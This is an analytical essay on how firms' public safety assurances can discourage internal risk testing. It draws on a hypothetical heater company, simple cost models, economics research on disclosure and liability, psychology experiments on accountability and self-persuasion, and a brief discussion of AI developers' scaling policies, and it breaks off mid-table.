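# How public safety assurances by firms affect their internal risk priorities

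## What a safety assurance is and how it can affect the firm that gives it

A safety assurance is a statement to the public, customers, investors or regulators that a product is safe or that its risks are under control. Companies that sell heaters, medicines and aircraft give such assurances, as do nuclear reactor operators and artificial intelligence (AI) developers. An assurance can also change how the firm itself behaves. Once a firm has told the public that its product is safe, discovering that it isn't would do the firm more harm than before, and people in the firm may begin to avoid finding out. The assurance may also lead the firm to make the product as safe as its customers now believe it to be.

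A contrary finding is an internal test result, estimate or report that conflicts with an assurance the firm has already given. An internal risk priority is a hazard's rank within the firm. The amount of money, staff, testing and management attention a hazard receives shows its rank better than the firm's published list of concerns does. For example, a manufacturer may describe fire as its main concern but employ only one part-time engineer to study it.

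### Claims about the product and promises about conduct

A safety assurance can be a claim about the product, such as "This heater is safe to leave on overnight," or a promise about the firm's conduct, such as "We will run every new model for 2,000 hours and publish the results." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* similarly distinguishes assertions, which aim to describe how things are, from promises, which commit the speaker to a future course of action.

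Claims and promises also differ in what should change when the words don't match the facts. The entry illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical. But if the man has picked up the wrong item, he should change what is in the trolley, whereas if the detective has written down the wrong item, he should change the list. A claim about a product is like the detective's list, so when the heater overheats, the company has to change its words. A promise is like the shopper's list, so a company that has not run its promised 2,000 hours can put matters right by running them.

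Whether an assurance is a promise or a claim affects how easily a firm's own research can undermine it. People can promise only future things that they control, so a firm can usually keep a promise about its conduct by making an effort. But if a claim about heaters already in people's bedrooms is false, no effort will make it true. People can also ask how a firm knows that a claim is true, and a firm that cannot answer ought to withdraw it. The wording does not always show which kind of assurance a firm has given. "Our heaters will not catch fire" could be read as a promise, but it is safer to treat it as a claim, because one fire would make it false whatever the company had done to prevent it.

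Sales law in the United States can hold a firm to both factual claims and promises about its goods. Under the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), the state's version of a widely used commercial code, "any affirmation of fact or promise" about the goods creates a warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or intend to give one. Mere opinion or praise creates no warranty. A court could well hold a company to the claim that a heater is "safe to leave on overnight", but would be unlikely to hold it to "the heater your family deserves". Vague praise has little part in what follows because a firm risks little by contradicting it.

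### The process, followed through one heater

The proposed process is circular. Once a firm makes a safety statement, contradicting it becomes damaging to the firm. Managers have that damage somewhere in mind when they decide what to study, how to classify hazards and whom to tell. Their decisions change the firm's own estimate of the risk, which it uses to make its next statement.

A hypothetical company makes a portable electric heater. Its engineers run a prototype for 200 hours and find nothing wrong. The company prints "Safe to leave on overnight" on the box and sells 100,000 heaters in the first winter. So far, everyone has acted honestly and fairly sensibly.

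Before the company printed the assurance on the heater's box, a bad test result would have meant a redesign and a late launch. Now it would mean a recall, refunds, warranty claims, lawsuits from people who slept with the heater on, and perhaps the loss of retailers for the whole range. The retraction cost is what a firm loses by admitting that an assurance was wrong. Even an improvement can look like an admission, since a sturdier connector in next year's model may lead people to ask what was wrong with the old one. *Rule 407* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this worry. It stops plaintiffs from using later repairs or new safety devices as proof of negligence, and the accompanying note gives as the stronger reason a policy of not discouraging "steps in furtherance of added safety". The note also lists changes in company rules and the discharge of employees, but not tests or internal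 reports.

In spring, an engineer at the heater company notices browned plastic around the same connector in eleven returned heaters. She suspects that the connector works loose after about 1,500 hours of use, and she proposes running 200 heaters for 2,000 hours. Nobody forbids the test, and there is a respectable reason for each choice that follows. Her manager approves a 200-hour run because the company used that test before launch. The returns department records the eleven heaters as "cosmetic damage" because none of them burned. Her memo goes to the people who handle warranty claims and never reaches the safety committee.

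*Uncomfortable knowledge, the production of ignorance, and the trustworthiness of UK policing* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Bowles and colleagues, 2024) uses the social scientist Steve Rayner's typology of four ways institutions avoid what they would rather not know: denying the information, dismissing it as unimportant, diverting attention to a decoy activity, and displacing real action with a superficial substitute. The "cosmetic" label is a dismissal, and the short test is a displacement. The short test also fits a point Essén and Alvesson (2026) make in *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, that managers who ignore warnings for a long time often seek some information while avoiding the rest. A company that ran no test at all would look careless, even to itself. In the economic model Polinsky and Shavell (2012) present in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, firms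 learn more about the risks of their products when they may keep bad results to themselves, so the consequences of a finding affect whether anyone looks for it.

Suppose that one heater in every hundred has a connector that fails at around 1,500 hours. If the company runs 200 heaters for 2,000 hours, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If it runs them for only 200 hours, the chance is zero, and would still be zero with 20,000 heaters, so the short test provides no information about this fault. But the safety file now has an entry reading "200 units, no failures", and the returns database contains no case of overheating. Anyone who relies on these two records will lower their estimate of the fire risk, and that is reasonable given what the records contain. Senior managers are especially likely to rely on them because, as Fenton-O’Creevy and colleagues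 note, when employees keep quiet about problems, good news moves up the organisation and bad news stays hidden. Fire drops from second to ninth on the company's list of hazards, although the heater has not changed, and next year's engineering budget goes to a quieter fan.

In autumn a new marketing manager asks the safety committee whether the company may print "Trusted overnight in 100,000 homes". The committee checks the file and agrees. Nobody is lying, but part of the evidence for this second assurance comes from decisions that protected the first. By the end of the next winter, 300,000 heaters are in use, so a retraction would cost more, and a new proposal for the long test will meet more resistance than the engineer's did.

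None of this is inevitable. The manager could have approved the 2,000 hours, a clerk could have chosen another code, and an outside laboratory or a house fire could reveal what the company did not look for.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

If a company neglects a hazard after calling its product safe, the assurance may not have caused the neglect. Several better-known causes leave much the same records.

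The simplest is lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, a lie is an insincere assertion. If the heater company had run the long test, seen the connectors fail and printed the new box anyway, it would have lied about a known danger. In the process described above, the speakers believe what they tell the public, and the problem is how they came to believe it. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022) exclude fraud and deception from *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* for a similar reason, although they admit that the boundary is not always easy to draw. They treat wilful ignorance as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly people wish not to know and how hard it would be to find out. The engineer's manager could have found out with one signature, while the marketing manager saw only the file and would first have had to suspect that something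 was wrong with it.

A firm may refuse a precaution to save money even if it has never publicly assured anyone that the product is safe. Long tests, for example, occupy equipment and staff for months, and a company with thin margins might refuse one for that reason alone. Cost is a less convincing explanation when the precaution is cheap. If a sturdier connector adds a few pence to each heater and managers still refuse it, they probably have another reason.

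People can also get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and Alvesson and colleagues summarise it as a process in which people know of a risk, depart from the procedures meant to contain it, and come to regard the departure as normal. Browned plastic alarms the returns department in the first year, but by the third year the staff assume that all old heaters look that way. This can happen without anyone thinking about the wording on the box, and it could happen just as easily at a company that had made no claim about overnight use.

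Regulatory capture, by contrast, is a failure within the regulator, whose officials come to serve the industry they oversee, for instance by accepting a weak standard that the industry wrote. The heater company might then know how safe its connectors are and have no need to avoid that knowledge, because no official would act on it.

These explanations can be true together, and in real organisations they often are. Attributing a decision to an assurance requires evidence that someone rejected a study, a measure or a classification because of what it would imply about an earlier assurance. A note from the engineer's manager reading "we can't run that on a heater we tell people to leave on all night" would be such evidence, but a note that the test bench has no free slot until April would not. If the company pays for the long test on another heater for which it has made no overnight claim, that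 is suggestive but weaker evidence. Timing matters as well, since a manager who turned down a test before the company had made any statement was not protecting that statement.

The test is strict and will miss some cases in which an assurance played a part, because people seldom write such reasons down and seldom have only one. Essén and Alvesson list motives that earlier research has found, including the wish to avoid liability, damaged relationships and anxiety, as well as optimistic commitments that lead people to disregard contradictory signals. They expect the mix of motives to shift as warnings accumulate. The test can also count cases wrongly, because managers who testify after an accident may find it more comfortable to blame the pressure to reassure than their own judgement.

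### Why public agencies belong in the comparison

Evidence good enough to pass such a test usually comes from official inquiries, which can demand documents and question witnesses. Many of those inquiries concern public agencies, so some of the most useful cases do too. An agency has no sales to lose, but if it admits that it was wrong to reassure people, it can lose funding, political backing and its reputation, and its officials can lose their careers. Like a firm, it must decide what to study, how to classify hazards and whom to tell.

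Research on public bodies supports the comparison by showing that organisations can avoid bad news without a profit motive. This is a reason to doubt that money alone explains the same behaviour in firms. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues found all four of Rayner's forms of avoidance in material on police forces in England and Wales. In *Public Sector Organizational Failure*, Hendy and Tucker (2020) used testimony from a public inquiry to trace collective denial in a British hospital, which they attribute partly to organisational loyalty and professional identity. Neither work isolates the effect of a public assurance.

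### The opposite hypothesis

A public statement may also make a firm behave better. Managers who have told customers that a heater is safe to run overnight have a reason to make sure it is, and a safety engineer can cite the claim on the box when she asks for money. The argument is stronger for promises about conduct, because outsiders can check whether the firm has kept them, and there is evidence that some of these promises have worked.

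AI companies make a current version of this argument. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a policy of if-then commitments, under which it should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain levels of dangerous ability. Anthropic (2026) describes the intended effect as "an internal forcing function" and credits the policy with leading it to develop better methods of blocking content related to chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) argues that such policies work because companies will try to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have publicly set themselves. Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind and led the drafting of Anthropic's latest version, so he knows the subject well but is not a detached observer.

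He also writes that risk assessment under the old policy felt "subject to distortive pressure". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report this as one of the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. They explain that reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. This does not prove that anyone gave in to the incentive, and in May 2025 the company did switch on stricter safeguards when, by Karnofsky's account, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

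So a promise, like a claim, can discourage a firm from finding problems, depending on what it promises. Suppose the heater company announces that it will recall any model in which more than one heater in 10,000 overheats. This is a serious commitment that gives the engineers a reason to fix the connector, but it also gives the returns department a new reason to record overheating as "cosmetic damage". If the company instead promises to send every model to an outside laboratory for 2,000 hours of testing and publish whatever the laboratory finds, it cannot keep that promise without looking for problems.

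## Why a firm that has called its product safe may choose not to test it

A safety study costs money now and pays off only if it finds a hazard that is cheaper to fix than to leave alone. It is less likely to pay off for a firm that has called its product safe, because if the study finds something wrong, the firm must pay the cost of retracting that assurance as well as the repair bill.

### The value of a study with and without an assurance

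Let q be the chance that a product has a certain hazard, and let a be the chance that the hazard, if unfixed, causes an accident. The accident would cost the firm A. Fixing the hazard costs F, and the study that would reveal it costs c.

Take first a firm that has given no assurance. If the hazard exists and the firm does not look for it, the firm loses aA on average. If it looks, it finds the hazard and pays F instead. The study is therefore worth

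q(aA − F) − c.

Now let the firm have told the public that the product is safe, and let R be the retraction cost. An accident costs A + R, since it shows everyone that the assurance was wrong. A finding costs F + R, since the firm has to withdraw the assurance in order to act on it. The study is worth

q(a(A + R) − F − R) − c.

If the hazard exists, the firm is certain to pay R if it finds it, but pays R only with probability a if it doesn't look, so R doesn't cancel out. Subtracting the first formula from the second shows that the assurance lowers the value of the study by qR(1 − a), the retraction cost multiplied by the chance that the hazard exists and would never have caused an accident.

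Suppose that q = 0.1 and that, in any unit of money, A = 1,000, F = 40, c = 5 and R = 150. A firm that has given no assurance runs the study if a, the chance that the hazard causes an accident, is above 0.09, while a firm that has given one runs it only if a is above about 0.21. If a is 0.15, the study is worth 6 to the first firm and −6.75 to the second, so only the first runs it.

The second firm would refuse the study even if someone else paid for it. With c at zero, the study is still worth −1.75 because the firm would rather risk the accident than face a certain retraction. Offering a free test is one way to distinguish the effect of an assurance from ordinary cost-cutting, since a firm that only wants to save money has no reason to refuse a free test for a hazard worth fixing.

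The formula also implies that if a hazard is nearly certain to cause an accident, the firm may as well find out early, because it will have to retract its assurance anyway. An assurance does most to discourage the study of hazards that will probably stay hidden, which the public is also least likely to discover from experience. A firm with many such hazards can expect most of them to do no harm and a few to cause accidents it could have prevented.

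### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the study always finds the hazard if it is there, that the finding becomes known, and that the firm must then fix the product and retract its assurance. It also assumes that the retraction costs the same after a finding as after an accident, and that the firm bears the whole accident loss. The table gives the value *a* must exceed for the firm to test, with the other figures unchanged.

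| Situation | Firm tests if a exceeds |
|---|---|
| No assurance | 0.09 |
| Assurance given, R = 150 | 0.21 |
| Assurance given, R = 450 | 0.37 |
| Firm tests before giving the assurance, or can repair in secret | 0.08 |
| Retraction costs 30 after a finding, 150 after an accident | 0.10 |
| Insurer pays 80 percent of A, no assurance | 0.45 |
| Insurer pays 80 percent of A, assurance given, R = 150 | 0.69 |

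A firm that can repair its product in secret pays F but not R after a finding, and the repair saves it from paying A + R later. It therefore has slightly more reason to test than a firm that has given no assurance. The same is true of a firm that tests before giving its assurance. Having already given an assurance makes a study less valuable to the firm, although planning to give one makes it more valuable.

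Once the product is in people's homes, a hazard is hard to fix secretly because a recall is hard to hide, so the firm must either announce the hazard or keep quiet about it. For the hazard with a 15 percent chance of an accident, announcing it costs 190 and keeping quiet costs 172.5 on average, which is also the average cost of never having looked. The firm would therefore keep quiet about what a study found, so the study has no value to it.

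Courts and legislators can make silence more expensive by punishing firms that knew of a danger and hid it, for example under statutes on false statements. If the punishment adds 500 to the cost of an accident, a firm that knows of the danger expects to lose 247.5 by keeping quiet, so it will disclose the danger. But a firm that doesn't know still expects to lose only 172.5. The punishment therefore gives it a reason not to test, unless firms that should have tested are punished too.

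The public can change the result by being more forgiving of firms that disclose hazards themselves. If retracting an assurance costs a firm less after a test finds a hazard than after an accident, the assurance can encourage testing. It does so when a, the chance that the hazard causes an accident, is greater than the first cost divided by the second. If the costs are 30 and 150, the assurance gives the firm more reason to study any hazard for which a is above 20 percent. This is the hypothesis that public statements improve safety, expressed in money, and it depends on how much better customers treat a firm that discloses a hazard than one whose hazard is revealed by an accident.

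Somebody else may also find the hazard first. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, point out that firms have an incentive to test their rivals' products and get the unsafe ones blocked from sale. This threat gives a firm a reason to test its own product only if it expects to be treated worse when a competitor exposes a hazard than when it announces the hazard itself. Otherwise, it loses nothing by waiting. Plambeck and Taylor also find that competitors test each other's products less when a regulator does its own testing, and that firms may then work less hard to meet the standard.

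A firm has a more respectable reason to hesitate when the test is imperfect. If a study wrongly reports a hazard in 5 percent of sound products, and the firm retracts each time, false alarms add 0.9 × 0.05 × 150, or 6.75, to the expected cost, which is more than the study costs. An honest safety engineer could reasonably ask for a better test before running this one, and outsiders would have difficulty distinguishing her from a manager who was stalling.

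The calculation also treats the firm as one person who will face both the retraction and any later accident. A manager who would have to explain a retraction this year, but will probably have changed jobs before any accident, gives the later loss less weight. If he gives it half weight, a must exceed 0.18 for him without an assurance and about 0.42 with one.

### What economists say about choosing to learn

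Economists came to a related conclusion by studying laws that require firms to disclose what they know. They usually start from an argument that such laws are unnecessary, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. If sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost, the best seller will reveal its quality to stand apart from the rest. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until only the worst seller stays silent and buyers can infer that its product is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Dranove and Jin list several assumptions behind it, including that sellers have complete information about their own products. A company that has never run the long test lacks that information.

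Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite dropped this assumption in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In their model, a seller decides whether to test its product, and buyers cannot see whether it has. If the law lets the seller withhold results, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and failed, because testing is free. The seller therefore does best to test and publish. If the law requires the seller to publish every result, buyers can believe that a silent seller has not tested, and the seller may prefer not to. Dranove and Jin describe this as a result about costly testing, but Polinsky and Shavell, as well as Bar-Gill and Porat in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017), note that the model assumes free testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. Merck's decision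 not to run a planned heart trial of its painkiller Vioxx may be a similar case.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm makes a different product and does not know how much harm it will cause. A firm can pay to find out, at a cost that differs from firm to firm, and can then prove the result to buyers. Buyers know the range of possible harms but not which firms have tested. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Silence makes buyers only somewhat suspicious, because they cannot tell firms that are withholding bad results from firms that never tested.

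Suppose a product's expected harm is either 0 or 4, with equal chances. A firm earns 25 if buyers believe the harm is 0, 16 if they expect 2, and 9 if they know it is 4. (A straight-line demand curve can produce these figures.) Under a duty to disclose, a firm that investigates earns 25 or 9, an average of 17, while one that doesn't investigate earns 16, so the information is worth 1.

If disclosure is voluntary and half the firms investigate, buyers expect a harm of about 2.7 from a silent firm, and that firm earns about 13.4. A firm that investigates earns 25 if it publishes its result and 13.4 if it stays silent. The average is 19.2, about 5.8 more than it would earn without investigating, so the information is worth about 5.8. Any firm whose study would cost between 1 and 5.8 will therefore run it if it may withhold the result, but not if it must publish.

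Polinsky and Shavell find that either a duty to disclose or the freedom to keep quiet can leave society better off, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which is better. A duty gives buyers everything that firms know, while the freedom to keep quiet leads firms to learn more but lets them withhold the worst of it. They assume that the state can discover, at least some of the time, whether a firm has information it should have disclosed.

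The dilemma would disappear if governments could require the right tests, but Polinsky and Shavell's examples show large gaps in what they require. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous.

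In Polinsky and Shavell's model, no firm has given an assurance beforehand, and firms investigate because they hope a good result will raise sales. Adding an assurance to the example makes the reluctance to test much stronger. If buyers believe a firm's statement that its product is harmless, the firm already earns 25, and a good result can add nothing. Under a duty to disclose, investigating would lower its average earnings to 17, so leaving accidents aside, it would pay up to 8 to avoid learning the truth. With no duty, it would withhold a bad result and go on earning 25, so the study would be worth nothing for sales. This depends on customers trusting the firm, since fully rational ones would ask what the assurance was based on.

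An earlier article by one of the same authors, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), seems to point the other way. Shavell concluded that sellers who are allowed to withhold their findings spend too much on investigation, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. This is because some information helps a seller get a higher price without making the item more valuable.

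Bar-Gill and Porat show how much this depends on the assumption that the seller knows no more than the buyer before any investigation. Their example is a woman who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor, but if she would have to show the buyer the report, she may prefer not to, and to sell the house as an ordinary one whose owner never checked. Under a duty to disclose, the sellers with the most reason to worry are the ones who don't investigate.

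The engineer with eleven browned heaters is in much the same position as this homeowner. Companies usually have some idea of where a hazard might be before they decide whether to study it, so I find Bar-Gill and Porat's assumption more realistic for product safety. In their basic model, a duty to disclose still does better than a right to keep quiet, because secrecy encourages more investigations but buyers never hear the bad news from them. Secrecy can do better when, for instance, the seller uses what she learns to make repairs before the sale. They also consider requiring disclosure only after the contract is concluded, which gives the seller more reason to investigate than a duty to disclose beforehand, but less than a right to keep quiet.

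In practice a firm can also choose which test to run. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that when sellers choose what information a test provides, pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. It also concludes that a social planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass. The heater company's 200-hour run was a pass/fail test of this kind.

### Liability and insurance

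Accident law affects the decision through A, the part of the loss that the firm itself has to pay. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a legal standard. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares the two rules. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads firms to gather the socially best amount of information and to take the right care. Negligence may or may not do so, depending on whether courts consider only the care a firm took or also its decision to become informed. If they consider both, they could punish a company for never having checked a heater for a loose connector, as well as for selling it with one.

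Strict liability also removes the problem with disclosure in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Consumers who know that they will be fully compensated do not care how risky the product is, so publishing the firm's results does not affect sales. By the same reasoning, much of the retraction cost would vanish, because customers would have no reason to leave. But this assumes that money can make up for any injury, and it can't make up for a death in a house fire. Under a negligence rule, their conclusions about disclosure still hold, because firms in the model meet the legal standard and so never have to pay damages.

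Shavell's 1992 results assume that firms have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that when insurance is available, learning about its risk can leave a firm worse off. An uninformed firm can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that it is high-risk and faces higher costs, and it cannot insure against that discovery afterwards. The information also helps the firm choose the right precautions, so whether the firm gains from investigating depends on which effect is larger.

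Insurance also affects a firm that has given an assurance, because an insurer may pay for an accident but is much less likely to pay for lost trust. The firm then gains little by preventing the accident but still fears having to retract its assurance, which is why the last two figures in the table are so high. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because insurers commonly renew liability policies each year and can charge more to customers with a history of losses, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle note.

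### How much a retraction costs

The figure of 150 for R was invented, and real values are hard to measure. Most of the evidence comes from recalls. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), found that shareholders of drug and car companies lost much more after a recall than the recall cost. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little evidence of significant losses. So researchers have disagreed about whether a large general penalty exists, at least for cars.

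A firm's total loss after a recall also overstates R, the additional loss that comes from having been believed. Any company that recalls a product has to repair it and will probably lose some customers, whatever it said beforehand. Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild came closer to measuring R in *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), which compared car makers in the United States. Those with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty when they recalled their cars. This supports the idea that firms lose more when people expected more of them. But a reputation for quality comes from years of road use and magazine reviews as well as from the company's own statements, so the result is only indirect evidence about assurances.

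Whether a public safety assurance discourages testing depends on how much a firm would lose by disclosing a problem compared with being caught. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017), by Meike Eilert, Satish Jayachandran and colleagues, examined car recalls that followed safety investigations. It found that investors punished companies for delay, which should have encouraged prompt recalls. Yet companies took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. Severe problems may take longer to diagnose, or managers may have feared the immediate damage from admitting a serious problem more than the later damage from delaying. All these companies already had an investigation under way, whereas a firm deciding whether to run a study can still hope that nobody will ever look into the risk.

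## How speaking for a product changes what its makers believe

The manager in the cost calculation knew how likely the hazard was and feared having to admit it. But speaking for a product can also change how likely a person thinks a hazard is, and a manager who sincerely believes there is nothing to find will turn down a study for that reason alone. With the earlier figures for a firm that has given no assurance, and a hazard with a 15 percent chance of causing an accident, the study is worth 6 if the chance that the hazard exists is 10 percent. A manager who has come to believe that the chance is only 4 percent values the study at −0.6 and refuses it without considering the retraction cost.

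Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this process in experiments. None of the experiments below involved a safety assurance, so the evidence is indirect. One of the best-known findings has also replicated poorly.

### Defending a position already taken

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They told one group that all answers were anonymous. They told the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. They described this participant as liberal to some, as conservative to others, and told the rest nothing about the participant's views. Half the people in the study wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinion on a scale, and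 half wrote them down afterwards.

Two scorers then graded the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at the worst crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. The table gives the average scores.

| Whom the participant had to answer to | Thoughts written before giving an opinion | Thoughts written after giving an opinion |
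|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to answer to a stranger made people think harder if they had not yet taken a position, and less hard if they had. The published test statistics imply that the gap between 2.05 and 1.39 on the seven-point scale is roughly 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Giving an opinion made no difference to how hard people thought if they would never have to defend it. This suggests that an engineer's private view that a heater is safe may have little effect on how she thinks until the company prints it on the box and she has to answer for it.

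Most participants held liberal opinions, and those who had already stated them listed more liberal thoughts than those who had not (2.16 per issue against 1.72), while the number of conservative thoughts hardly fell. They mainly added arguments for what they had said rather than forgetting the other side. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that this could be preparation for the conversation as well as a change in their private views, so the experiment shows one-sided thinking more clearly than altered belief.

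Ten years later, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability produce self-criticism. Self-criticism is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know, and which cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement. Tetlock repeated the main conditions to Government Executive (2017), adding that people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have "previously said or done". A safety committee that questions an engineer before launch can meet these conditions. They are harder to meet after launch, because everyone in the room knows the safety claim on the box.

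Accountability is therefore a poor remedy if it comes at the wrong time. In a chapter for the National Academies, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2011) list experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which it made them more defensive.

### Investing again after a failure

Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment on people who stick with a failing decision. He asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for product development, while others read that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. In the other three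 conditions, the division chosen first received an average of roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw argued that people invest more in a failure they are responsible for in order to justify their first decision.

Attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated it in Polish with 365 participants, one and a half times as many as Staw had, and found no sign of the effect. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, whether or not they had made the first choice. Later results support Staw slightly more. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022, and the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of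 Commitment* (2025) reports "partial support".

Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues also dropped this step from their replication, because writing a justification could improve people's memory of the material and because Staw's hypothesis concerned responsibility alone. But the written justification is the part of the experiment most like a safety assurance. Making a decision may have little effect on people's later judgement, and defending it may have more, which would fit the results of Tetlock and his colleagues. A replication with and without the written justification would test this directly.

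The sunk-cost effect, a related tendency to continue with something because one has already spent money on it, has firmer support. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 98 effect sizes from research published since 1976 and found clear evidence for the effect, although its size depended on the type of decision. Familiarity with economic decision-making did not reliably protect people from it. However, they studied money already spent and deliberately did not search for research on escalating commitment. Their analysis therefore supports the idea that companies persist with bad projects, but provides little evidence about whether vouching for a project makes them do so.

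Researchers have also had trouble reproducing a proposed remedy for escalation. Itamar Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people escalated less when they had to answer for how they decided than when they had to answer for the result. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records that a team led by Stefan Schulz-Hardt could not reproduce this in 2021, even in a second experiment that put participants under stronger pressure to account for themselves.

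### Persuading oneself in order to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because sincere speakers are more convincing. If he is right, people's beliefs may begin to shift as soon as they know they will have to make a case, before they say anything in public.

Megan Smith, Trivers and William von Hippel tested this in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017). They offered 306 online participants a bonus for writing a persuasive text about a man called Mark. Some had to make Mark look likeable, some had to make him look unlikeable, and the rest could describe him as they saw him. Before writing, participants watched short videos of Mark and could stop at any time. In some sequences he behaved well at first and badly later, and in others the reverse.

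People who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They then thought better of him, and other participants found their texts more convincing. Likewise, people who had to criticise him stopped sooner if he behaved badly in the early videos, then thought worse of him and wrote more convincing texts. The bias came from when participants decided they had seen enough, since nobody hid or misread a video and everyone told the truth about what they had seen. A safety team could introduce the same bias if it ends a test programme after 200 good hours but extends one that begins with a failure.

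In *Deception and self-deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele report two experiments on confidence, with 688 participants in all. After participants completed a difficult intelligence-type task, the experimenters told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. The experimenters then privately asked all participants how well they thought they had done, and paid them for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade others were significantly more overconfident, even though this reduced their pay for accuracy. The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, and those whose confidence rose because of it became more persuasive.

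People in a laboratory task have little to draw on except their impression of themselves. For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele therefore studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side and became more confident that it was the stronger one. These shifts were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after debaters had heard opposing arguments for an hour, and even when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers.

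This experiment is the most useful one for judging assurances because it assigned debaters to sides at random. A company's spokespeople may have taken the job because they already admired the product, so their confidence doesn't show that speaking for it changed their beliefs. The debaters' beliefs shifted toward their assigned side even though they knew it had been chosen by chance.

### When one person's denial spreads

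Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) uses an economic model to explain when people in a firm will correct a colleague's mistaken belief and when they will come to share it. The people in the model care about what eventually happens, but they also feel hope or dread about the future. When bad news arrives about a joint project, each person can accept it or, with some effort, talk himself out of it. Those who accept the news stop working on the project, and those who deny it carry on.

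In a simplified version with invented numbers, four managers run the heater project. If all four push ahead, each eventually gains 8 if the heater is sound and loses 8 if it has a dangerous fault. If only some push ahead, everyone's gain or loss shrinks in proportion. Pushing ahead lowers a manager's payoff by 2.5, and denying bad news lowers it by 2. Hope or dread counts half as much as the outcome itself, and a manager in denial fully believes that the heater is sound.

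The managers then learn that the heater is faulty. If the other three accept the news and stop, the fourth gets 0 by doing the same. If he denies it, he gains 4 from hope, spends 4.5, and later loses 2, for a total of −2.5, so he does better to accept the news.

If the other three deny the news, he cannot stop them. If he stays realistic, he will lose 6 and suffer dread worth 3 in the meantime, a total of −9. If he joins them in denial, he enjoys hope worth 4, spends 4.5 and later loses 8, a total of −8.5. Denial is now slightly better for him, because his colleagues have made the truth so unpleasant to think about.

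Suppose instead that the heater is safe but dull, and will earn each manager 4 if they all go ahead with it. A manager then benefits when colleagues overrate the heater, because they work on it. The table compares the two cases.

| Bad news | What the other three do | Result of accepting it | Result of denying it |
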